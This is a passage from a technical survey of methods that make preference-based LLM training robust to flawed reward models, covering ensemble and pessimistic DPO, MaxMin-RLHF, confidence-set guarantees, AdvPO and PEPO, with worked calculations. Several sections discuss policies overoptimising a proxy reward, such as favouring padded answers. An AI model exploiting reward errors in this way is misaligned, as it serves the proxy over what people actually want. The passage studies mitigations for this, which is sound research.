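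This holds even if the designer names a single reward model. Training determines $\lambda$, which depends on $\gamma$, $\beta$, the targets and the data and is not set by hand.

How much caution does this buy for a single target? A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the answer in an idealised case where the pairs come from the reference policy and the policy can take any form. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the trained policy is optimal for

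$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{\gamma}{4\beta}\Big(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\Big),$$

up to a constant for each prompt. The KL term takes most from the responses whose probability training has multiplied most. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the largest $\gamma$ in their summarisation experiments, a response loses one point of reward only after training has made it about 400 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bottom of the range they searched, a fivefold increase is enough.

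Reward model A from the padding example scores a plain, a padded and a bad answer $(1, 3, 0)$. With $\beta = 1$ and a very large $\gamma$ of 1, $\lambda$ is 0.11, the effective reward becomes $(0.93, 2.47, 0)$, and padding falls from 84% of answers to 77%. Raising $\gamma$ further brings the policy closer to the reference policy, but in this idealised case it never changes the order in which the target ranks the responses. If the target overrates padding, the KL term can therefore moderate the padding, but only another member of the class can make the policy disfavour it.

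The same term can also be used without a reward model. Fisch and colleagues add it directly to the DPO loss and call the result pessimistic DPO. The class then contains every reward whose DPO loss is within some $\lambda$ of the lowest achievable. Suppose the data contain one comparison between two responses that the reference policy produces equally often. The loss approaches its lowest value, zero, as the reward gap between them goes to infinity. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the class includes every gap of at least about 2.25, and the forward KL is smallest at 2.25. With $\beta = 1$, the preferred response therefore gets about 90% of the probability instead of all of it.

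That stops the reward gap from growing without limit, but rather crudely. In a simplified analysis that treats each pair separately, Fisch and colleagues find that pessimistic DPO pushes every pair toward the same reward gap, $\log(\beta/\gamma - 1)$, no matter how much better the preferred response is. Distillation instead fits the gap that the target reward model assigns to that pair, and the target is trained on all the other comparisons too.

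### The smallest adequate class

The designer still has to pick the members of the class. Fisch and colleagues ask for the smallest class that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward, but they don't say how close an approximation must be to count as reasonable. A more serious problem is that the comparisons can't show whether any member meets that standard.

Suppose annotators compared plain answers with bad ones and never saw a padded one. Models A and B from the padding example, which differ only in how they score the padded answer, both predict that annotators choose the plain answer 73% of the time. They therefore fit the data equally well, as they would any number of held-out comparisons of the same type. Designers can use held-out data to rule out models that are wrong about familiar responses, but not to confirm that a model is right about the responses that training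 will move the policy towards. Finding the smallest class is harder still, because dropping A is safe only if a remaining model is close to the truth, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a class.

Like Mandal and colleagues, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) are critical on this point. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, they object that the need to construct these classes carefully limits their practical use. Their method distils from one reward model, which they call the Oracle, while also learning from the preference labels. They report higher expected rewards than the ensemble version of Fisch and colleagues' method on two datasets, one of them the summarisation data used below. But they say that the policy's alignment depends on the Oracle's quality and on how well it generalises. Their method therefore avoids the choice of a class but relies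 again on a single reward estimate.

A designer can instead start from a suspicion about how reward models go wrong. A bias toward length is the obvious candidate, since several earlier studies found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher.

### Five reward models that differ about length

Fisch and colleagues tested a class based on that suspicion, using TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They first fitted an oracle reward model to the comparisons, then relabelled every pair with it and treated its scores as the truth. In the relabelled data, the longer summary (by at least 10% in tokens) won 61% of the time.

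Each training set contains 30,000 pairs, selected so that the longer summary wins in 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of them. Every label is correct by the oracle's standard, and only the choice of pairs is skewed, so a model trained on the 20% set could easily learn that short summaries are good. The hard sets are the ones below 50%, because the shorter summary wins most of their pairs even though the oracle tends to prefer long summaries.

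For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. The comparison covered six methods:

| Method | What the policy learns from | Reward models it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The comparisons | The best fit only |
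| IPO, a DPO variant | The comparisons, aiming at a fixed gap between winner and loser | No explicit set |
| Distilled DPO (d-DPO) | One target | That target only |
| Pessimistic DPO (p-DPO) | The comparisons, plus the KL term | All with near-minimal DPO loss |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO (dp-DPO) | One target, plus the KL term | All close to the target |
| Ensemble DPO (e-DPO) | Five targets, plus the KL term | All close to any of the five |

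Fisch and colleagues published the oracle scores as a bar chart without printed values, so only the significance tests can be reported with confidence. On the sets from 20% to 50%, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$), and the ensemble generally did best. Above 60%, distillation from a single target did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO showed no advantage over the distillation methods, as one might expect if the target's information about each pair matters more than the KL term. Every method improved on the starting policy at every level of skew. The error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the finite test sample. Fisch and colleagues say that results were consistent across random seeds in pilot runs, but that they did not study this extensively because of the cost.

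Comparing e-DPO with dp-DPO isolates the effect of the five-model class, because the two methods share the KL term and differ only in the number of targets. On the hard sets, e-DPO generally did better than every single-target method, but Fisch and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. The evidence that distillation helps is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the five-model class helps.

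They also looked at which of the five reward models the policy matched. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy usually matched a reward model trained to favour long ones, and vice versa. They suggest that this explains the ensemble's success, since the policy could learn from reward models that didn't share the bias of its training data.

There is a simple reason to expect this pattern, although they don't discuss it. At the start of training the policy is the reference policy, so its implicit reward differences are all zero, and it best fits the target with the smallest reward gaps on the current batch. On a pair where the shorter summary is better, a reward model that favors length gives a small gap because quality and length count in opposite directions, while one that penalizes length gives a large gap because the two add together. In data full of such pairs, the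 minimum will tend to select the model that favors length, and training then moves the policy further towards it.

If that is right, the ensemble pushes against any bias in the training data, whether or not that bias is mistaken. This helps on the hard sets, because the oracle favors longer summaries and the data don't. On the 70% and 80% sets, the data and the oracle both favor longer summaries, so the ensemble pushes partly in the wrong direction and a single target does better. This explanation fits the reversal in the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

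The study also lacks a control with a single target trained on less skewed data. The longer summary wins half the time in one of the five subsets and 60% of the time in another, almost exactly the rate in the full relabelled data. A single target trained on either subset would remove most of the length skew without a class of targets. Fisch and colleagues' single-target methods instead use a reward model trained on the whole skewed set. The ensemble's advantage could therefore come from having several targets or just from including a better one.

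Without a planted bias, the class adds very little. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, Fisch and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, judge pairs of answers:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
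| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The ensemble leads a single target by 0.2 points when both are compared with the starting policy. In direct comparison with DPO, its net lead is 2.8 points. Distinguishing that lead from chance at the usual 5% level would take nearly 5,000 independent test prompts, and the results have no confidence intervals. Fisch and colleagues fairly call the gains modest.

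They also mention an unbiased setting on TL;DR, presumably the middle of the range of skews. Distillation still beat DPO and IPO on the 50% set, where longer and shorter summaries win equally often. They report no test in either direction for the 60% set, which is closest to the oracle's own rate.

All of this depends on the designers knowing which bias to vary, and they knew because they had planted it. Length is also about the easiest bias to work with, since a program can count tokens. To build the same class around flattery, a developer would first have to decide how flattering each response is. Fisch and colleagues also made an ensemble with no particular bias in mind, using checkpoints from different stages of one reward model's training. It gave no gain, which suggests that five models are no better than one unless they differ about something that matters.

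The method also needs enough pairs that go against the skew in the training set. In the 20% training set the longer summary wins about 6,000 times, so a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can hold at most 7,500 pairs without repeats. More importantly, those 6,000 labels are correct. If annotators overvalue length, some of the long winners are mistakes, and varying the proportion of long winners won't reveal which ones. The experiment shows that a well-chosen class can correct for a skewed sample of good judgements, but it doesn't test whether one can correct for bad judgements.

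### One reward model for each group of people

Reward models can differ without any of them being biased or mistaken, because they can represent people who want different things. To capture these differences, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a target class with one reward model for each group of annotators.

Their starting point is what ordinary reward modelling does to disagreement. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the annotators and prefers one response to another with probability $p_u$, the pooled data show the average,

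$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),$$

and a single reward model fits that average. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that prefers a detailed answer 90% of the time, and the other 20% to a group that prefers it 10% of the time. The pooled preference is 74%, which a reward gap of about 1 explains. The first group's own gap is 2.2 and the second's is −2.2, so the fitted reward describes nobody.

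Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on this mismatch. The distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of group $u$'s own reward is at least $\epsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))/(4D)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ bounds the size of the reward model's features. The bound is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. From it they derive what they call an impossibility result, which says that a policy trained on the pooled reward serves group $u$ less well than the best policy for that group.

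The result's name is a little too strong. A single policy can't be optimal for two groups whose optimal policies differ, so a max-min policy will also fall short for at least one of them. The result shows that pooling causes a shortfall and that the bound on it is larger for smaller groups. It doesn't show that any other way of dividing the shortfall between groups is better. Whether another way is better is an ethical question.

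Chakraborty and colleagues use an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which the policy should do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They treat group membership as hidden and learn it with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward model. The policy then maximises the lowest reward among the groups, minus the KL penalty.

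Their illustration uses IMDB film reviews. Most of the simulated annotators care about positive sentiment but not length, and a minority care about conciseness but not sentiment. Ordinary RLHF on the pooled comparisons produced very positive text and ignored conciseness. The example shows the problem with pooling clearly, but it is an easy test for the alternative. A review can be both positive and short, so the alternative can help the minority without making the majority much worse off. Where tastes are opposed, as in the example of the detailed answer, no response suits everyone and the rule has to impose a compromise.

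The formula looks the same as the worst-case objective for an uncertain reward, but the class has a different justification. When the set represents ignorance, one reward is true, the set has to contain something close to it, and better data should shrink the set. When the set represents disagreement, each member describes some group's preferences, so more data make the members more accurate but give no reason to drop any of them. Taking the minimum then prioritizes the worst-served group rather than guarding against error. The shares $\eta(u)$ do not appear in the objective, so a group with 1% of the annotators is treated the same as one with 99%.

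Some of the mathematics carries over to groups of people, along with some of its mistakes. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), a paper mainly about training with safety constraints, says that the max-min problem can be solved by finding the least favourable group and training on its reward alone. The two-response counterexample to Fisch and colleagues' theorem refutes this too. If its two reward models represent two groups with opposed tastes, the max-min policy gives each group an average reward of 0.5, while training on either group's reward alone gives that group 0.73 and the other 0.27.

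Comparing groups is also difficult because the objective in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* does not subtract the reference policy's reward, so an arbitrary constant in one group's scores can decide which group counts as the worst off. Subtracting that reward makes the rule compare how much each group gains from training, but the scales of those gains may still not be comparable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a large reward gap means that a group chooses consistently, not that it cares a great deal. A group whose members feel strongly but disagree among themselves will have small gaps, so it will seem to gain little from any policy.

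A related problem affects methods that skip the reward models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) starts from data already sorted by group and minimises the highest DPO loss of any group. But some groups' preferences are harder to predict than others. If a group splits 60 to 40 on every pair, no policy can bring its loss below 0.67, whereas a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The first group may therefore still have the highest loss after the policy has learned its preferences as well as possible, even though the second group's loss could still fall.

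*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* does acknowledge that minimising the worst loss can hurt average performance, and offers a mixture:

$$(1 - \chi) \sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g) \;+\; \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$, and $\chi$ ranges from 0, which gives a weighted average, to 1, which gives the pure worst case. Setting the weights $\mu_g$ requires deciding how much each group should count, a decision the egalitarian rule avoids. *MPO* (2025) also raises a practical objection to group-based RLHF.

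 According to *MPO*, balancing several competing objectives makes training unstable, and fitting one reward model per group before running reinforcement learning is expensive.

Someone also has to decide what the groups are. If the data are already sorted into groups, whoever sorted them made that decision. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with differences of race, ethnicity, age and gender, but their algorithm groups annotators by the choices they make, so the resulting clusters may not match any of those categories. The researcher still has to set the number of clusters.

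The choice of groups matters because the minimum depends only on which groups exist. Splitting a group into two with identical preferences changes nothing, but merging a minority into a larger group removes its separate protection, since the merged reward model averages its preferences away. Adding a group whose preferences directly oppose another's can keep the policy from moving away from the reference policy. Comparison data cannot show which division is right, however much is collected, so the justification has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a legal or political view of who is entitled to separate consideration. People who use the model but never annotated anything have no reward model in the class.

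When a target class is built from groups, each group's reward model is still an estimate. A small group supplies few comparisons, so the estimate is likely to be least accurate for the people the egalitarian rule is meant to protect. Guarding against this error as well would require a set of plausible reward models for each group.

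## How large must the set be to carry a guarantee?

A designer picks the members of a target class by judgement, so nobody can say how likely the class is to contain the true reward. A statistical alternative is to include every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Such a set contains the true reward with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and theorems then limit how far the trained policy can fall short. But these sets are large, and nobody can check the theorems' conditions for language models. A much smaller set can give a Bayesian a similar guarantee, provided the prior and the model are right.

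### Every reward that fits nearly as well

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a class $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate reward functions, such as all those that a given neural network can represent. They find the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat r$ and keep every candidate whose log-likelihood $\ell(r)$ is within some slack $\zeta$ of the best:

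$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{ r \in \mathcal{G} : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \big\}.$$

Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic version of DPO has an implicit set of this kind, but its slack is a by-product of training. Here the theory sets $\zeta$ to make the set a confidence set, which contains the true reward with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over repeated samples of comparisons.

The set has a simple shape when the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with $d$ fixed features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

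$$\sqrt{(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)(\theta - \hat\theta)} \;\le\; \rho, \qquad \rho = C_0 \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ averages $(\phi_1 - \phi_2)(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^\top$ over the $n$ compared pairs, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide in the others. $B$ is an assumed limit on the length of $\theta$, $\gamma$ reflects how flat the preference curve can get, and $C_0$ is a constant the theorem doesn't specify. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the ellipsoid finite in directions with no data.

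The worst case over an ellipsoid has a formula. Let $g$ be the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference policy's. Then the lowest gain over the set is

$$\hat\theta^\top g \;-\; \rho \sqrt{g^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} g},$$

which is the estimated gain minus the radius times a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the move $g$.

With plenty of data the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around its peak, and the two constructions coincide: a slack of $\zeta$ gives an ellipsoid with a radius of $\sqrt{2\zeta}$ standard errors. For 100 features, the textbook 95% slack is about 62. With 30,000 comparisons, a reward function therefore stays in the set if its average loss per comparison is within 0.002 of the best. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the allowance rises to 0.07. (Guessing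 at random gives a loss of 0.69.)

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which this much caution is necessary. The policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons $n$. The policy that maximises the worst-case reward has a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Neither policy has a KL penalty, and one constructed problem doesn't show how common such problems are.

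### One bound in full

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy that does best in the worst case over $\mathcal{R}$ (with the reference policy's reward subtracted), and $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ any policy one would like to match. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\, C^2 \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}},$$

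where $c$ is a fixed constant and $\mathcal{N}$ is, roughly, the number of reward functions in the class that differ noticeably in their predictions. The bound needs five assumptions:

1. The comparisons are independent, and people choose according to a known curve, such as Bradley-Terry, applied to the true reward $r^*$.
2. The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains $r^*$.
3. Every reward in $\mathcal{G}$ lies between 0 and a known $r_{\max}$. This fixes $\kappa$, which is one divided by the lowest slope of the preference curve over the possible reward gaps. Under Bradley-Terry, $\kappa$ is 9.5 for $r_{\max} = 2$ and 150 for $r_{\max} = 5$. The number of comparisons needed grows with $\kappa^2$, so this change alone multiplies it by about 250.
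4. The slack is $\zeta = c' \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$, so whoever builds the set must know the constant $c'$ and the size of the class.
5. The data cover the target policy, meaning that the coefficient $C$ is finite.

The coefficient compares each candidate's error on the target policy with its error on the data:

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{tar}}}[r^* - r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^* - r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\big((r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2)) - (r(y_1) - r(y_2))\big)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

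If some candidate predicts every comparison in the data correctly but is wrong about the responses the target policy favours, the denominator is zero, so the bound is infinite.

The proof starts from the fact that the true reward is in the set with probability $1 - \delta$. When it is, the true gain of $\hat\pi$ over the reference policy is at least its worst-case gain, which is at least the target policy's worst-case gain because $\hat\pi$ maximises that quantity. The true gain of $\hat\pi$ therefore falls short of the target's by at most the gap between the target's true and worst-case gains. This gap is the error of some reward model in the set on the target policy. $C$ bounds that error in terms of the model's error on the data, which is small because the model is in the set. The same argument holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward.

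Setting the target equal to the reference policy makes $C$ zero. Under the other four assumptions, the trained policy is then at least as good as the reference policy with probability $1 - \delta$, regardless of the data's coverage, which matters only for improving on the reference policy.

Suppose again that the annotators never saw a padded answer, and that the class allows scores for padded answers both above and below the true one. Then $C$ is infinite for every target policy that pads more or less often than the reference policy. It can still be finite for a policy that only replaces bad answers with plain ones. The theorem guarantees a result close to the best policy of that kind, but gives no guarantee relative to policies that change how often answers are padded.

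Coverage is hard to satisfy for long responses. If the class contains every possible reward function, $C$ can be as large as the square root of the biggest ratio between a complete response's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. If the policy gives each of 200 successive tokens a probability 10% higher than the data does, that ratio is about 190 million. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step isn't enough in general, because people judge whole responses. A more restricted class, such as linear rewards, can make $C$ much smaller, but it also makes the second assumption harder to believe.

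Finding the policy that does best against $\mathcal{R}$ is also computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on fit with a penalty for fitting badly.

### What more comparisons of the same kind can't settle

The ellipsoid does not narrow with more data in a direction along which no compared pair differs. Zhu and colleagues recommend a $\lambda$ that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and substituting that value into the formula gives a half-width of $\sqrt{2}\,C_0 B$ in such a direction for any $n$. In that direction, the set consists of all the weights the analyst was willing to consider at the start.

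Nobody writes down such a limit for a neural network, so the choice of reward class sets it implicitly, and can as easily make the uncertainty set too small as too large. Suppose all the annotated answers are between 50 and 100 words long, and people prefer the longer ones. A reward linear in length might give each extra word 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.001. It then predicts a gain of 8 points for going from 100 to 500 words, with a standard error of 0.4. If people actually find 500-word answers tiresome, the confidence set excludes the truth, and more data from the same range will only tighten it around the wrong value. A class that lets the reward bend after 100 words would include the truth, but also nearly every other possible score for long answers.

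The choice between these classes depends on how one believes preferences extend beyond the data. Increasing $\zeta$ or $\rho$ doesn't help, since a larger radius still admits only members of the chosen class.

New comparisons of the right kind do help. Zhu and colleagues point out that their ellipsoid identifies the pairs worth asking about, namely those whose feature difference the data cover worst. *OPRIDE* (2026) makes similar use of a confidence set built around the maximum-likelihood estimate. It looks for two policies whose values are most uncertain within that set and asks for a preference between samples from them. Its guarantee still contains a coverage coefficient for the original dataset.

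### Three attempts with language models

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, built an ellipsoidal uncertainty set for a working reward model. The model's network turns a prompt and response into a feature vector $e(x,y)$, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a score. Their method, AdvPO, treats the features as fixed and places all the uncertainty on the final layer's weights. It also subtracts the reward of reference responses, and the experiments mostly used annotator-preferred answers as references. AdvPO needs only one reward model in memory, rather than the several that an ensemble needs.

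The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and includes an additive constant that the method then drops. There is a further problem, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. Their ellipsoid takes its shape from

$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{responses}} e\,e^\top,$$

which adds up the features of individual responses, not the differences within pairs. Zhu and colleagues have an example of two responses with features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Comparing them reveals only the second weight, because both share the first feature. But $M$ grows in both directions with each comparison, so at a fixed radius AdvPO treats the first weight as increasingly well known. If all the annotated answers were polite, AdvPO would barely penalise a policy for becoming rude.

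The radius no longer comes from theory either. Zhang and colleagues tried squared radii of 1, 5, 10 and 15 and chose the one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. They explain that a very small $\delta$ makes training too pessimistic, a large one may exclude the true reward, and the best value is hard to know in advance. Tuning the radius this way is reasonable, but the resulting set has no known probability of containing the true reward.

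The experiments used LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, which are now small and dated. In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, plain PPO overoptimised, while AdvPO largely avoided doing so. The uncertainty estimate also rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward, with correlations of 0.98 on Anthropic's dialogue data and 0.99 on TL;DR. The correlations for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models were 0.79 and −0.59. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

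Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared responses to 200 dialogue prompts and 100 TL;DR posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or it declared a tie. The table shows AdvPO's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
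| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| The same uncertainty, as a penalty on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The second row best isolates the effect of the ellipsoid, because both methods have the reference responses. Neither lead in that row is significant at the 5% level by a simple sign test, but the two combined are. On TL;DR, AdvPO beats its own version without reference responses by as much as it beats plain PPO, so the reference responses probably account for most of the gain there. In the third row, using one worst reward model for the whole policy did better than penalizing each response separately, which supports the earlier point about the worst case.

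A more recent paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026), does use a separate penalty for each response. It gives each response its own reward interval, $\hat r(x,y) \pm k(x,y)$. The worst case is always the bottom of the interval, so the robust policy can be obtained without retraining by multiplying each response's probability under the ordinary DPO policy by $e^{-k/\beta}$ and then rescaling.

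The widths come from a graph for each prompt, with responses as nodes and comparisons as links. Suppose annotators compared the plain answer with the bad one 100 times and the padded answer with the bad one once. The formula then gives relative widths of 0.34 for the plain answer, 0.34 for the bad one and 0.67 for the padded one. Because the plain and bad answers have equal widths, their widths cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, and the padded answer becomes less likely relative to both.

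Ahmed and colleagues prove that the intervals hold with high probability, but only if comparisons connect all the responses. A language model's training data typically contain one pair of responses for a prompt, and the model will generate responses outside that pair. The theorem doesn't apply there, and the language-model experiment doesn't use it. In that experiment, on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, they replaced the interval width with a score based on how clearly the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58%, while the average gap in log-probability rose from 22.0 to 23.1 at the strongest setting. They don't report whether the responses improved. In a small gridworld, where the theory does apply, robust DPO earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and violated constraints 73% less often.

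An ensemble can carry a guarantee if its members learn from separate data, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ parts and trains a slightly pessimistic DPO policy on each. It then applies a correction to put the members on a common scale, and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member assigns it.

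No single member has to be close to the true reward. For any given response, each member has some chance of underestimating it, and since the members learn from different comparisons, the chance that they all overestimate it falls exponentially with $L$. Taking the minimum separately for each response then gives a lower bound on the rewards. To cover all prompts $\mathcal{X}$ and responses $\mathcal{A}$ at once, the theorem asks for

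$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac{7}{2} \log\frac{|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$

With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the set needs 84 members. If the responses are all sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs about 7,300. The bound on the shortfall also grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, $|\mathcal{A}|$, which makes it useless at that scale. The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which every prompt and response has its own separate parameters, and Barla and colleagues call the extension to general models an open problem.

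The PEPO experiments used ensembles of two or three members. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The nearest competitor, a DPO variant with its own theoretical guarantee, reached 70.7% and 82.8%. On Mistral and one other model, adding more members made results worse because each member had less data. The theory predicts some loss of this kind, but it also requires far more members than worked best. The results therefore support the method but are only weak evidence that the theorem explains why it works.

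### A smaller set for a Bayesian

All the confidence sets above are designed to contain the true reward, which is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. The guarantee only requires that the trained policy's worst-case value over the set be no higher than its true value. A set can meet this requirement with high probability even if it almost never contains the true reward.

Suppose the reward is linear in 100 features and the posterior over its weights, given the comparisons, is Gaussian with mean $m$. If distances are scaled so that the posterior standard deviation is 1 in every direction, the squared distance of the true weights from $m$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. The 95% point of this distribution is 124.3, so a 95% credible ball centred on $m$ has a radius of $\sqrt{124.3} \approx 11.2$.

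Now take one policy, with feature difference $g$ from the reference policy. Its gain is a single number, $\theta^\top g$, with posterior mean $m^\top g$ and standard deviation $\|g\|$. With 95% posterior probability the gain exceeds

$$m^\top g - 1.645\,\|g\|.$$

This is exactly the worst case over a ball of radius 1.645. The ball contains the true weights with probability below 1 in $10^{58}$, because in 100 dimensions nearly all the probability lies about 10 standard deviations from the centre. The guarantee still holds because weights that are far from the centre overall can be close to it along the one direction that matters for the policy.

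Gupta (2019) shows in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that sets based on confidence regions are larger than a Bayesian guarantee requires, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of unknown parameters. Petrik and Russel (2019) make a similar argument in *Beyond Confidence Regions* for planning problems where the environment's response to actions is unknown. They use Bayesian inference to choose the set's size and position, and get less conservative plans with the same guarantee.

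The developer picks the policy after seeing the data, because its estimated reward is high. For a Bayesian, this selection makes no difference, since the posterior already conditions on the data and the data determine the policy. But this argument relies on the prior to correct for the selection, as a numerical case shows.

Suppose each of the 100 true weights is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each is measured with an error that also has standard deviation 1. The policy takes a step of length 1 in the direction the measurements most favour. Its estimated gain is typically about 14.1, but its true gain is only about 7.1, because the step partly follows the measurement errors. With the correct prior, the posterior mean halves every measurement, which removes this bias. A flat prior, which treats all values of the weights as equally plausible beforehand,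 leaves the measurements unchanged.

| Prior | Radius in posterior standard deviations | Lower bound on the gain (true gain about 7.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.645 | 5.9 |
| Correct | 11.2 | −0.8 |
| Flat | 1.645 | 12.5 |
| Flat | 11.2 | 3.0 |

With the correct prior, the small set gives a valid and useful bound, while the large set is so large that it includes a reward of zero for everything, and the robust policy never leaves the reference policy. With the flat prior, the small set's bound is almost always far above the true gain, so only the large set is safe. That set is the ordinary confidence set, and its radius has to be large because optimizing the policy can exploit reward errors in any of the 100 dimensions.

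Gupta also proves that his smaller sets have good frequentist properties in the limit of unlimited data, when the prior stops mattering. A reward model with thousands of features and large gaps in its data is far from that limit.

AdvPO's tuned ellipsoid is much smaller than a 95% confidence set. If the linear model held exactly, the ellipsoid with the largest candidate radius would extend at most 2.7 standard errors in any direction, because $M$ is at least twice as large as the information the comparisons carry about the weights. A 95% confidence set for 4,096 weights would have to extend about 65 standard errors. So if AdvPO's ellipsoid protected the policy, it probably didn't do so by containing the true reward.

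The model itself can also be wrong, and a correct prior over its weights doesn't fix that. In the answer-length example, a Bayesian who is certain that reward is linear in length will be just as confident and wrong about the 500-word answer as the maximum-likelihood analyst. For a neural reward model, nobody writes down the prior, which is implicit in the architecture, pretraining and fitting procedure. Approximating the posterior adds its own error. A developer who uses the smaller radius is relying on the model, the implicit prior and the approximation.

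## How does a Bayesian ensemble represent uncertainty about preferences?

The smaller uncertainty sets in the Bayesian approach require a posterior over rewards, which nobody can compute exactly for a language model. Yan and colleagues use a substitute that takes little compute, a single reward model with five output heads that each give a score and a standard deviation. Policies trained with it did slightly better on capability benchmarks than policies trained with ordinary RLHF. But the training loss doesn't train the standard deviations to match the errors in the scores, and all five heads learn from the same earlier reward model, so the ensemble is Bayesian only in a loose sense.

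### Five heads on one base model

Yan and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward model to comparisons, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Write $\hat p$ for the probability this model gives to the recorded choice in a pair. They then train the five-head model to reproduce those probabilities. The heads share a base model that turns a prompt and response into features, and head $i$ turns the features into a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. During training the head's score is a random draw, $r_i = \mu_i + a\,\sigma_i$ with $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and the loss on a pair is

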